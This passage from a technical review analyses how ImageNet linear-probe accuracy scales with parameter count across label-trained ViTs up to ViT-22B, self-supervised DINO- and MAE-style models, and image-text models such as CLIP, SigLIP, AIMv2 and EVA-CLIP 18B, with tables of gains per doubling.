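| L/16 to g/14 | 86.66 → 88.51 | 1.74 | 1.06 | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| g/14 to G/14 | 88.51 → 88.98 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| G/14 to e/14 | 88.98 → 89.26 | 1.09 | 0.26 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| e/14 to 22B | 89.26 → 89.51 | 2.47 | 0.10 | 2.3% | 0.9% |

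The slowdown also appears when gains are measured as the share of errors removed per doubling (last column) rather than in percentage points. This share is nearly constant up to ViT-g, at about 1 billion parameters, and then falls from about 9% to about 1%. However, the step from L to g also switched to smaller patches, which probably contributed to its gain.

A roughly twelvefold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 4.3 points from ViT-B to ViT-g, but by only 0.5 points from ViT-G to ViT-22B.

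The last gain, 0.25 points, is 125 of the 50,000 test images, which is probably too large to be due to the choice of test images. If only one of the two models were right on 2,000 of the images, chance would typically shift the gap by about 45 images. But the series has only one pretrained model of each size, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if Google repeated the pretraining.

### Was ViT-22B trained for long enough?

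Djolonga and colleagues acknowledge diminishing returns but write that "there is still a notable improvement at this scale". For ImageNet alone, "notable" is generous, since the improvement took 5.5 times as many parameters. Chen and colleagues had already described ImageNet gains as saturating when they trained ViT-e in 2022.

Another possible explanation is that ViT-22B was undertrained for its size. It processed fewer images than the two models just below it:

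| Model | Images processed, billions | Images per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | 20.5 | 11.1 |
| ViT-e | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| ViT-22B | 11.6 | 0.5 |

These figures don't prove undertraining, because larger models learn more from each image. Zhai and colleagues recommended training a larger model for fewer steps when there is enough data. Undertraining also can't explain why the gain per doubling in the ten-shot results had already more than halved between ViT-g and ViT-G, since ViT-G had processed more images.

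The 2021 results allow a rough estimate of how much longer training would have improved ViT-22B. When Zhai and colleagues doubled training from 8.2 to 16.4 billion images, ten-shot errors fell by 2% for B/16, 5% for L/16 and 2.5% for ViT-g. If ViT-22B's errors on the full probe also fell by 2 to 5% per doubling, matching ViT-e's 16.4 billion images, which would take half a doubling, would add 0.1 to 0.3 points. The final step would then add 0.14 to 0.21 points per doubling of parameters instead of 0.10, still less than the 0.26 of the step before. On this estimate, short training explains some of the last drop in gains, perhaps more than half, but not the general slowdown. The estimate could be too low if a model this large benefits more from extra training than the smaller ones did.

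Other differences between ViT-e and ViT-22B make the effect of the last increase in size hard to interpret. ViT-22B had the higher learning rate and the new layer design. Chen and colleagues ran ViT-e's last 100,000 training steps twice, with different image cropping, and averaged the two sets of final weights, which was not done for ViT-22B. The training data may have differed too. Chen and colleagues name the 3-billion-image JFT-3B as ViT-e's dataset, while Djolonga and colleagues give about 4 billion images for ViT-22B but also say both models were trained on the same data.

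Another result in the ViT-22B paper suggests that the ImageNet probe understates the model's progress. Djolonga and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet without training a probe. They took each model's original classifier, which predicts JFT categories, and mapped its predictions to ImageNet classes.

| Model | Original classifier, translated | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 70.7 | 84.20 |
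| L/16 | 73.9 | 86.66 |
| g/14 | 76.3 | 88.51 |
| G/14 | 76.6 | 88.98 |
| e/14 | 76.7 | 89.26 |
| 22B | 78.5 | 89.51 |

The translated scores are lower, presumably because the two sets of categories don't match well and the models weren't trained on ImageNet's labels. But ViT-22B leads ViT-e by 1.8 points on these scores, seven times its lead on the linear probe. It would be surprising for a badly undertrained model to lead by this much with the classifier it was trained with.

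The lead may be smaller on the probe partly because every model learns how ImageNet uses its labels from 1.28 million labelled examples. Many of the remaining errors may then be on ambiguous images, where better features can't help. ViT-22B's linear probe also beats ViT-e's by 2.8 points on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs. So the ImageNet curve probably flattens more because of ImageNet's limits than the features' limits, with short training as a smaller cause. Probes at several points during ViT-22B's training would help to settle this, but Djolonga and colleagues report results only for the finished model.

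### Private data and later label-trained models

JFT is private, so researchers outside Google can't retrain any model in the series, extend ViT-22B's training or check the labels. Because of this, Zhai and colleagues repeated part of their study on ImageNet-21k, a public dataset, and found the same general pattern. But ImageNet-21k has only about 13 million images, too few to test the trend for models with billions of parameters.

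The closest thing to an independent check comes from Meta. In *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining*, Singh, Duval and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 6.5 billion parameters on 3 billion Instagram images, using hashtags as labels for 28,000 classes. Before training on the labels, they trained each model with MAE, a self-supervised method. The images are private, but Meta released the models, so anyone can probe them. Models of every size were trained on the same data for one pass, which makes the comparison across sizes cleaner than Google's.

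Meta's main ImageNet results are for fine-tuned models, so they can't be added to the linear-probe table. ViT-H scored 89.3%, the 2-billion-parameter model 89.7% and the 6.5-billion-parameter model 90.1%. Accuracy rose by 0.25 points per doubling of parameters over the first step and 0.23 over the second. Google's fine-tuned models also gained 0.23 points per doubling between ViT-g and ViT-e. The two companies used different images and labels but found similar returns between roughly 1 and 6 billion parameters, and Meta's gains show little sign of slowing within that range. Google's fine-tuned scores stop rising only between ViT-e and ViT-22B, and Meta has no model that large.

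Singh and colleagues also found that the extra self-supervised round could matter more than size. A 2-billion-parameter model with the extra round beat a 6.5-billion-parameter model trained on labels alone.

In *Getting ViT in Shape*, Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) adjusted the proportions of a 400-million-parameter model and fine-tuned it to 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet. It outperformed ViT-g, which has about 2.5 times as many parameters, under identical settings. The researchers, several of whom had worked on ViT-22B, presented this as a challenge to "blindly scaling up vision models". Results like this weakened the case for building a model larger than ViT-22B.

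Newer models often use labels in only one stage of training. Mishra and colleagues, also at Meta, first train a model to fill in hidden patches, then to predict hashtags, and finally to match images with captions. A ViT-H scored 87.1% on ImageNet after the hashtag stage and 87.3% after the caption stage. Their best model has about 2 billion parameters and reaches 89.3% with a linear probe. This equals ViT-e's score and is within about 0.2 points of that of ViT-22B, which is roughly ten times as large, although the probes used different protocols and image sizes.

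According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on vision-language models, pretraining on labels is still widely used, but labels capture only a narrow part of the information in an image. Labelling a photograph "dog" does not directly train the model to recognise how many dogs there are, where they are standing or what is behind them. According to the same text, label-trained features can also transfer poorly to very different images, such as documents and medical scans.

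## Models trained on images alone, up to 7 billion parameters

The largest self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, have about 7 billion parameters, roughly a third as many as ViT-22B. Between 1 and 7 billion parameters, each doubling adds 0.3 to 0.5 points of ImageNet accuracy. Below 1 billion there is less evidence, and most of it comes from older methods whose features work poorly with a linear probe.

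### Matching a student to a slowly updated teacher

The leading image-only models descend from DINO, a method from 2021. DINO trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take several random crops of one image and change their colours at random. DINOv3 uses two large crops and eight small ones.
2. Run all the crops through the student, but only the large ones through the teacher.
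3. Pass each class token through a small extra network, the head, which scores the crop against many thousands of categories. Nobody defines these categories in advance. They take shape during training.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and compare the student's probabilities for one crop with the teacher's for another.
5. Update the student to reduce the difference, then move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

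The comparison uses the same cross-entropy loss as a linear probe, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label:

loss = −Σ_k p_teacher(k) × log p_student(k)

For their largest DINO-style model, Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, used 262,144 categories and updated the teacher at every step by this rule:

new teacher = 0.994 × old teacher + 0.006 × student

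At this rate, the influence of any past version of the student halves about every 115 steps. The teacher is in effect an average of the student's recent versions, so it is a steadier target than the student.

Student and teacher could agree perfectly by producing the same output for every image. In this failure, called collapse, either every image is assigned to one category or every image's probability is spread evenly over all categories. DINO-style methods prevent the even spread by dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax. The teacher's temperature is lower than the student's, so its probabilities are more concentrated. With two categories scored 1.0 and 0.8, a teacher at temperature 0.04 gives the first category 99%, while a student at 0.1 gives it 88%. DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores to keep every image from being assigned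 to one category. DINOv3 instead adjusts the teacher's outputs over a batch until all categories receive about the same share.

This training suits linear probes because the student can only predict what the crops have in common. One crop may show a dog's head and another its back, in different colours, but both show the same dog. ImageNet labels also describe content that usually survives cropping and colour changes, so features that help the student tend to separate ImageNet classes.

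When Seitzer and colleagues removed random colour shifts, blurring and similar distortions from JEM, a newer student-teacher method, attentive-probe accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.8%. They believe that the distortions stop the model from matching views by pixel-level details. But a model that learns to ignore exact colours this way will do worse on tasks that depend on them.

*DINOv2* (2023) combined DINO's comparison of whole images with a comparison of patches taken from iBOT. The iBOT part hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's categories for them. A third term, KoLeo, pushes the features of different images apart. DINOv3 begins with the same mixture:

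loss = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 × L_KoLeo

The DINOv2 team trained its models without labels on 142 million images, chosen to resemble existing research datasets. Earlier attempts to go beyond ImageNet had mostly used uncurated collections, and feature quality usually dropped. A breakdown that Fan and colleagues reproduce implies that about four fifths of DINOv2's images either belonged to ImageNet or were included because they looked like ImageNet images.

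### Predicting missing pixels or the next patch

MAE works on a single view of an image. With a ViT-B/16, it hides 147 of the 196 patches, and the backbone processes only the 49 visible ones, which saves a great deal of computation. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the backbone's outputs along with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared error:

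loss = average over hidden pixels of (predicted value − true value)²

After pretraining, researchers discard the decoder and keep the backbone.

This loss doesn't train the model to ignore details that don't matter for classification. Predicting the right shade of grass can reduce the error as much as predicting the right animal. The decoder's several layers also do part of the prediction, so the backbone can encode information in a form that a linear classifier, which has no further layers, may not be able to use.

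The older MAE models nevertheless form a rough size series. *ViTAMINS* (2026), which compares methods on ImageNet, lists 68.0% for an MAE ViT-B after 1,600 passes through the ImageNet training set. Fan and colleagues list 76.6% for a ViT-H with about the same amount of training. Accuracy rises 8.6 points over 2.9 doublings of parameter count, or about 3 points per doubling, and each doubling removes about 10% of the errors. These rates are approximate because the two scores come from different papers.

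MAE improves with size much faster than any current model with billions of parameters, but it starts from a low level. Even the ViT-H is less accurate than a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels, which *ViTAMINS* reports at 81.8%. Details of the training task matter more than size in this family. For ViT-B, *ViTAMINS* lists scores from 56.7% for SimMIM, another pixel-prediction method, to 70.4% for CAE, which also learns by filling in hidden patches. That range is wider than MAE's gain from ViT-B to ViT-H.

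Several teams kept the masking but replaced pixels with a more abstract target. I-JEPA, for example, predicts a teacher's features for the hidden regions. *Self-Supervised Learning From Images With a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran, 2023) reports that I-JEPA beats MAE on ImageNet linear probes and needs less than a tenth of the computation to pretrain a ViT-H. Fan and colleagues, however, list only 68.8% for an I-JEPA ViT-H, almost 8 points below MAE. Their I-JEPA model was trained on a broader dataset, ImageNet-22k, and processed less than half as many images as the MAE model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two training tasks.

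CAPI predicts which cluster a hidden patch's features belong to. Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) report 83.8% for a CAPI ViT-L in *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches*, but acknowledge that masked models in general still lagged behind the best models. Although they describe their probes as linear, the 83.8% is probably an attentive-probe score, because Seitzer and colleagues credit the paper for the attentive probe they use on ImageNet.

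Fan and colleagues scaled MAE well beyond ViT-H, training models with 1 to 5 billion parameters on 2 billion web images. Training became more likely to diverge as the models grew, so they lowered the learning rate by a third and lengthened the warm-up. They tested these models only as the image encoder of a language model that answers questions about pictures, not with linear probes. Average accuracy on those questions rose from 49.2% to 51.5%.

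Another line of research copied language models more directly. OpenAI's iGPT (2020) shrank each image and predicted its pixels one at a time in reading order, while Apple's AIM (2024) predicted the pixel values of the next patch. This training makes the last layers predict the next piece of the image rather than describe the image as a whole. A linear probe on iGPT therefore worked best on a layer near the middle of the network, and AIM's developers relied on attentive probes. Both models reached about 7 billion parameters, but they are now mainly of historical interest, and neither has a series of final-layer linear-probe scores to compare with those of newer models. Apple's later AIMv2 also predicts text, so it belongs with the image-text models.

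### Web-DINO from 1 to 7 billion parameters

The best-controlled comparison of model sizes comes from Fan and colleagues, who used the DINOv2 method to train five Web-DINO models on the same 2 billion web images. Every model processed each image once, at 224 pixels. The researchers kept the published DINOv2 recipe, including the batch size and learning rate, for every model so that changes in accuracy would reflect model size.

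The parameter counts in the table are computed from the models' published shapes.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Linear probe | Points per doubling | Errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.13 | 84.70 | – | – |
| 2B | 2.08 | 85.16 | 0.52 | 3.4% |
| 3B | 2.94 | 85.66 | 1.00 | 6.6% |
| 5B | 4.93 | 85.84 | 0.24 | 1.7% |
| 7B | 6.44 | 86.00 | 0.42 | 2.9% |

From 1B to 3B, accuracy rises by 0.96 points over log₂(2.94/1.13) = 1.38 doublings of parameter count, or 0.70 points per doubling. From 3B to 7B, it rises by 0.34 points over 1.13 doublings, or 0.30 points per doubling, less than half the earlier rate.

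That slowdown depends heavily on the 3B model, which scores 0.19 points above a straight line with a slope of 0.53 points per doubling. The other four scores are within 0.07 points of that line. If the 3B model scored slightly high by chance, there may be no slowdown within this range. The 5B and 7B scores differ by only 80 of the 50,000 validation images. Fan and colleagues trained one model of each size, so we can't tell from the series how much of this unevenness is due to chance.

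Using one recipe for every size makes the models easier to compare, but it may put the larger ones at a disadvantage. The DINOv2 team developed the recipe for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a model six times as large may need different settings. The larger models also processed fewer images per parameter, falling from about 1.8 for the 1B model to 0.3 for the 7B model, compared with 0.5 for ViT-22B. Training the 7B model on more images raised its accuracy to 86.5%, so the measured slope probably understates how much size could improve accuracy with longer training.

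The models also differ in shape. The 1B model has 40 layers and a width of 1,536, while the 2B model has 24 layers and a width of 2,688, so the 0.46-point difference in their accuracy reflects shape as well as size. The 2B to 7B models are more alike, with 24 to 32 layers.

Size helped only when the training images were varied enough. Fan and colleagues also trained 1B, 2B and 3B models on ImageNet-1k alone for 300 epochs. These models scored lower than the ones trained on web images, and their accuracy didn't improve with size.

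The researchers conclude that self-supervised models haven't saturated at 7 billion parameters and that scaling them further is promising. They base this mainly on tests that ask questions about images, where accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. They describe the improvement on standard vision tests, including ImageNet, as modest.

### JEM and a second test of DINOv2

In October 2026 Seitzer and colleagues at Meta published another comparison across sizes. They trained models with DINOv2 and with their own method, JEM, at 300 million, 1.1 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Both methods used the same 140 million images, which the team selected by following DINOv2's procedure. Every run lasted 500,000 steps.

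JEM (joint-embedding multi-view) is a simpler student-teacher method that has no class token and compares only patches. The student and teacher receive overlapping crops whose patch grids line up exactly. For each patch in the overlap, the student predicts the teacher's probabilities over 4,096 categories. Most student crops also have half or more of their patches hidden, depending on crop size.

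Instead of balancing the categories indirectly, JEM includes a term that measures how informative the predictions are. Training maximises this quantity over a batch of images, separately for each patch position:

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which is highest when probabilities are evenly spread and zero when one category has all the probability. Suppose four images are assigned with certainty to four different categories. The average prediction is evenly spread and has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39, while each individual prediction has an entropy of zero, so the information is 1.39. The information falls to zero if all four images are assigned to the same category, because both entropies are zero, or if each prediction is spread evenly over all four categories, because both are 1.39. The information term therefore penalises both forms of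 collapse. Without it, a JEM ViT-L reached 10.3% on ImageNet, compared with 82.8% for the full method.

A further term keeps the descriptions of an image's patches from all becoming the same. It does this by preserving the pattern of similarities between patches found in the teacher's earlier layers. A ViT-L trained without the term scored only half a point lower on ImageNet. When the larger ViT-g was trained without it, the patch descriptions grew steadily more alike after about 250,000 steps, which harmed segmentation.

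Seitzer and colleagues report attentive-probe accuracy, so their scores don't belong on the linear-probe curve, but they can still show how much each method gains from size. DINOv2 rose from 86.9% at 1.1 billion parameters to 87.7% at 6.7 billion, and JEM from 85.6% to 86.9%. The table compares these gains with Web-DINO's and with the gain from ViT-g to ViT-e, the closest step in Google's label-trained series.

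| Series | Probe | Parameters, billions | Accuracy | Points per doubling | Errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | linear | 1.1 → 6.4 | 84.7 → 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.5% |
| DINOv2, retrained | attentive | 1.1 → 6.7 | 86.9 → 87.7 | 0.31 | 2.4% |
| JEM | attentive | 1.1 → 6.7 | 85.6 → 86.9 | 0.51 | 3.6% |
| Google, trained on labels | linear | 1.0 → 3.9 | 88.5 → 89.3 | 0.38 | 3.4% |

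In all four series, each doubling of parameters removes between 2% and 4% of the ImageNet errors. Label-trained and image-only models therefore seem to benefit about equally from extra parameters, at least up to a few billion, despite their different data, tasks and starting accuracies. No image-only model exists at the size of ViT-22B, where Google's gains almost disappeared.

The two larger model sizes in the JEM study also differed in how many images they processed. Seitzer and colleagues used larger batches for larger models, so in 500,000 steps the 1.1-billion-parameter models processed 1.5 billion images and the 6.7-billion-parameter models 2.0 billion, counting repeats. Doubling the number of images improved Web-DINO's 7B model by about 0.3 points. At that rate, a third more images would add somewhat over 0.1 points, a small but noticeable part of DINOv2's 0.8-point gain.

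Seitzer and colleagues plot ImageNet accuracy for the 300-million-parameter models in an appendix but don't give the numbers. The ViT-L scores they report come from other runs, with different data and less training. For example, a JEM ViT-L trained for 250,000 steps on ImageNet-22k scored 82.8%, while a ViT-g trained for 500,000 steps on the same dataset scored 85.5%. The difference is 2.7 points over 1.9 doublings in size, or 1.4 points per doubling. But the ViT-g had processed three times as many images, so the effect of size alone is probably smaller. It could still be well above the 0.5 points per doubling that JEM gained between its two larger sizes, which would fit the slowdown in Google's series.

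### Why DINOv3 is a single point

DINOv3 has the highest linear-probe score of any image-only model in these comparisons, 88.4% at 512 pixels. Siméoni and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model for a million steps of 4,096 images each. They kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up because nobody could predict how long such a large model would keep improving.

ImageNet accuracy rose throughout the run, but segmentation accuracy peaked after about 200,000 steps and then declined. As training continued, the model's features for unrelated patches of an image became too similar. Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a second phase called Gram anchoring, which compares every pair of patches in an image and pulls the pattern of similarities back towards that of an earlier checkpoint. This improved segmentation considerably but lowered linear-probe accuracy slightly, from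 88.2% to 88.0%. A short final phase on larger images then raised ImageNet accuracy slightly.

The 88.4% doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Siméoni and colleagues didn't publish a smaller model trained from scratch on the same data with the same training phases. The smaller DINOv3 models were distilled from the 7-billion-parameter model, so their accuracy partly reflects that model's. DINOv2 isn't a suitable smaller comparison either, because Meta changed the dataset, patch size, position encoding and training length between the two generations.

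The JEM study helps separate some of these effects. On its attentive probe, a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 86.9%, a DINOv2 model with 6.7 billion scored 87.7%, and DINOv3, also with 6.7 billion, scored 89.0%. The sixfold increase in size added 0.8 points, and some combination of DINOv3's larger dataset, longer training and extra phases added the other 1.3. Attributing the whole 2.1-point gain to size would overstate the effect of size by a factor of two or more.

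In Siméoni and colleagues' own linear probes, DINOv3 scored 2.5 points higher than Web-DINO's 7B model, which is similar in size. That gap is nearly twice what Web-DINO gained between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

### No larger image-only models in 2026

No image-only backbone with more than about 7 billion parameters seems to have appeared in 2026. The largest models in Seitzer and colleagues' October comparison are Web-DINO, DINOv3, JEM and the retrained DINOv2, which all have about 7 billion. Other recent models in the comparison are much smaller. LingBot-Vision, released in 2026, has 1.1 billion parameters, and V-JEPA 2.1, which also learns from video, has 1.8 billion.

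Self-supervised training becomes harder to control as models grow, which may be one reason nobody has published a larger model. The student learns from a teacher built from its own past versions, so a small fault in the features can feed back into the training target. Seitzer and colleagues note that methods which work at small scale may train badly, or not at all, above 1 billion parameters. But their JEM runs remained stable at 6.7 billion, so instability may not be the whole explanation. Cost is another plausible reason, since doubling the model size would probably add only about half a point on ImageNet, even if the recent rate of improvement held.

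## Models trained on image-text pairs, up to 18 billion parameters

EVA-CLIP 18B, the largest backbone trained on image-text pairs, has 18 billion parameters, far more than any self-supervised backbone. But in the ImageNet linear probes of Siméoni and colleagues, it scores 87.9%, below the 89.1% of SigLIP 2, which has about 1 billion parameters. Within each model family with published results at several sizes, larger models score higher, but above about 1 billion parameters each doubling in size adds only a few tenths of a point.

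### Matching images with captions

CLIP trains two networks together. The image network, which is the backbone, turns each image into a vector, and the text network turns each caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. If u_i is the vector of image i and v_j the vector of caption j, both scaled to length one, the score for the two is

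s_ij = t × (u_i · v_j)

where t is a learned number that controls how far apart the scores are. The model has to pick the right caption for each image out of all N captions, and the right image for each caption. The loss is the cross-entropy of a linear probe, averaged over the two directions:

loss = −(1/2N) × Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ) + log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ) ]

In contrastive training, the model learns to distinguish each true image-text pair from the false pairs in the same batch. Larger batches make the task harder because they are more likely to contain a wrong caption that almost fits an image. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, for which random guessing gives a loss of ln 32,768 ≈ 10.4.

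The sums in this loss tie every score to the rest of the batch. SigLIP, a later Google method, instead treats each of the N² combinations as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ_i Σ_j log σ( z_ij × (s_ij + b) )

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), z_ij is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and b is a learned offset. The offset matters because a batch of 32,768 pairs has about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true. With a negative b, the model starts out classifying almost every combination as false. According to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), the sigmoid loss is meant to make training more scalable.

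In *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders*, Fini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) train Apple's AIMv2 on image-text pairs without a contrastive loss. They attach a decoder to the backbone and train it to predict the image patch by patch, then the caption word by word. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared error on the patches and the cross-entropy on the words.

### What captions add to the features

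Captions can include details such as colours, actions, drawing styles or the words on a sign, which a fixed list of categories may omit. The backbone has to encode these details whenever they help distinguish one caption from thousands of others.

Fini and colleagues ran attentive probes on two models of similar size, AIMv2-1B, which was trained with captions, and DINOv2 ViT-g, which was trained on images alone. AIMv2 did better on a dataset of infographics, scoring 71.7% to DINOv2's 59.4%. DINOv2 led by 83.0% to 79.7% on iNaturalist, which tests the recognition of plant and animal species. Web captions seldom name the exact species, which may be why they help less there. The two models also learned from different images, so captions may not fully explain either gap.

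Captions also contain little information about where objects are in an image. Using a linear decoder on the segmentation dataset ADE20K, Siméoni and colleagues measured an overlap score of 42.7 for SigLIP 2 and 49.5 for DINOv2. A high ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence that an image-text model's patch features work well.

### The OpenCLIP scaling study

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, repeated the training method on LAION, a public collection of pairs from the web. They trained five model sizes, from B/32 to g/14, on 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion pairs. Each run processed 3, 13 or 34 billion pairs, counting repeats. The ViT-H run took 279 hours on 824 GPUs, so they trained the two largest models only once each.

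The table gives ImageNet accuracy for linear probes trained on the full training set, without random crops. "13B" and "34B" are the numbers of pairs processed.

| Backbone | OpenAI's pairs, 13B | LAION-400M, 13B | LAION-2B, 13B | LAION-2B, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 75.61 | 74.90 | – | 76.93 |
| B/16 | 79.82 | 78.74 | – | – |
| L/14 | 84.39 | 81.77 | – | 83.46 |
| H/14 | – | – | – | 84.85 |
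| g/14 | – | – | 84.09 | – |

Cherti and colleagues found that probe error falls as a power law of training compute for models trained on the same data distribution. Because the trend is measured against compute, it combines the effects of model size and training length. They give fitted exponents for zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (−0.11 for their own models and −0.16 for OpenAI's), but not for the probes.

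The last column of the table allows a rough estimate for the probes. These three models processed the same number of pairs, and per pair H/14 needs 190.97 billion multiply-add operations against 7.40 billion for B/32, including the text network. So:

exponent = ln(15.15 / 23.07) / ln(190.97 / 7.40) = −0.13

At this rate, each doubling of compute removes nearly 9% of the errors. The ViT-g result is a useful check on this rate because the estimate didn't include it. The ViT-g run used more compute than the L/14 run and less than the H/14 run. A straight line between those two gives 83.9% for the ViT-g, which scored 84.1%.

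The ViT-g result also shows that comparing models by parameter count can mislead. ViT-g is 1.6 times as large as ViT-H but scores 0.8 points lower, because it processed fewer than half as many pairs. L/14 and H/14 are the only two models that differ in size but share a dataset, patch width and training length. Between them, accuracy rises by 1.39 points over 1.06 doublings in backbone size, or 1.3 points per doubling, and each doubling removes 8.0% of the errors. In Google's label-trained models, each doubling between ViT-L and ViT-g removed a similar 8.2%.

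The gain from larger models also depends on the training data. From B/16 to L/14, accuracy rises by 4.6 points with OpenAI's pairs but by only 3.0 with LAION-400M, although the architectures are identical and the training recipes closely matched. Each doubling of parameters removes 13% of errors with OpenAI's pairs and 8% with LAION-400M. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the datasets cause this difference. OpenAI's may resemble ImageNet more closely, while LAION was filtered using a small CLIP model that scored how well each caption fitted its image. Control runs with different batch sizes changed zero-shot accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, too little to explain the difference.

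Another control measured how much accuracy varies when the same pretraining run is repeated, which the Google and Meta series do not show. Two B/32 runs with identical settings reached zero-shot accuracies of 63.28% and 63.67%. This gap of 0.4 points is larger than the 0.25 points between the linear probes of ViT-e and ViT-22B. Linear-probe scores of large models probably vary less than zero-shot scores of a small one, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between one model and the next may still be due to chance.

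### Four families under one protocol

Siméoni and colleagues ran the same linear probe on the best available image-text models. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's contrastive family of the same name on image-text pairs and then on captioned videos.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, g/16 | 1.0 | Mainly sigmoid contrastive | 89.1 |
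| Perception Encoder, G/14 | 1.9 | Softmax contrastive | 89.3 |
| AIMv2, 3B/14 | 2.7 | Predicts patches and words | 87.9 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18B/14 | 18 | Contrastive | 87.9 |

This table can't measure how size affects accuracy, because the sign of the effect depends on the model families chosen. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points from SigLIP 2 to EVA-CLIP, or 0.3 points per doubling in size, but rises by 0.2 points per doubling from SigLIP 2 to Perception Encoder. The table omits InternViT-6B, another large image-text backbone, but adding it wouldn't solve the problem.

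EVA-CLIP also trails Perception Encoder by 2.3 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for the same classes, so the choice of validation images doesn't explain its deficit either.

### Why the largest model falls behind

Perception Encoder scores 1.4 points higher than EVA-CLIP 18B with about a tenth of the parameters. No experiment has separated the causes of this gap, but researchers have measured the effect of each likely cause in other work, and most of the effects are large enough to matter.

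EVA-CLIP is 3.2 doublings larger, which should add 0.3 points of accuracy at the rate of Google's last step (0.10 points per doubling), or 1.1 points at the rate of AIMv2's last step (0.34 points per doubling). A modest disadvantage in anything else can cancel a gain of this size.

Training data can easily affect accuracy more than model size does. In the OpenCLIP study, ViT-L/14 scored 2.6 points higher when trained on OpenAI's image-text pairs than when trained for the same length on LAION-400M. Training length also has a large effect, which is why the ViT-g scored lower than a smaller ViT-H that was trained for longer.

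The training recipe has improved since the first CLIP models. Bolya and colleagues started from a standard CLIP setup with a ViT-L and 2.3 billion pairs, then changed one thing at a time while keeping the data and compute fixed. They began training on small images and enlarged them in stages, which halved the compute without loss of accuracy, and used the freed compute to double the batch size. This added 0.6 points of zero-shot ImageNet accuracy. A different optimizer with a higher learning rate added 0.4 points, a final stage on larger images 0.5, a better position encoding 0.3 and attention pooling 0.3. Together the changes added 2.1 points, with no extra layers in the backbone's main stack. On a set of six ImageNet-style tests that includes harder images, they added 5.0 points. Linear-probe gains may be smaller, since a probe can compensate for some weaknesses in the original features.

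The protocol feeds 448-pixel images to models with 14-pixel patches, which may also have lowered EVA-CLIP 18B's score if it had no extra training at that size. Fini and colleagues found that the attentive-probe accuracy of an AIMv2 ViT-L trained at 224 pixels fell from 86.6% to 84.8% when they tested it on 448-pixel images. A version with extra training at 448 pixels reached 87.9%.

The probe may put AIMv2 at a disadvantage. Siméoni and colleagues describe a classifier on the class token, but AIMv2 has no class token, so its features must have come from somewhere else, such as the patch average. Fini and colleagues report 89.5% for the 448-pixel version of AIMv2-3B with an attentive probe, 1.6 points above the linear score. ViT-22B's linear-probe accuracy is also 89.5%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different kinds of probe.

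### Returns to size within a family

Among image-text models, AIMv2 gives the cleanest comparison across sizes. Fini and colleagues trained four models on the same mixture of data, and each processed 12 billion pairs at 224 pixels. All four have 24 layers and differ only in width, so the parameter count grows roughly as the square of the width, from 0.3 to 2.7 billion. The doublings in the table below are calculated from the widths because the published parameter counts are heavily rounded.

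The ImageNet scores come from attentive probes. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports linear-probe accuracy for the same models, averaged over 18 other datasets that range from flowers and pets to sketches and microscope images. The probes took the average of the final layer's patch representations as input.

| Model | Width | ImageNet, attentive | Errors removed per doubling | 18 datasets, linear | Errors removed per doubling |
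|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2-L | 1,024 | 86.6 | – | 79.4 | – |
| AIMv2-H | 1,536 | 87.5 | 5.8% | 80.6 | 5.0% |
| AIMv2-1B | 2,048 | 88.1 | 5.8% | 81.5 | 5.6% |
| AIMv2-3B | 3,072 | 88.5 | 2.9% | 82.2 | 3.2% |

ImageNet accuracy rises by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 points per doubling of parameters. The gain per doubling falls by about half above 1.2 billion parameters, much as it did in Google's series after ViT-g. The linear probes show the same slowdown on entirely different datasets, so ambiguous ImageNet labels are probably not the whole cause.

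Short training is a more plausible partial cause. Fini and colleagues found that larger models do worse than smaller ones when compute is scarce, but better with more compute. Longer training might increase the accuracy gain from the last increase in model size, but AIMv2-3B already processed about 4.4 images per parameter, close to the 4.2 of ViT-e and far above the 0.5 of ViT-22B.

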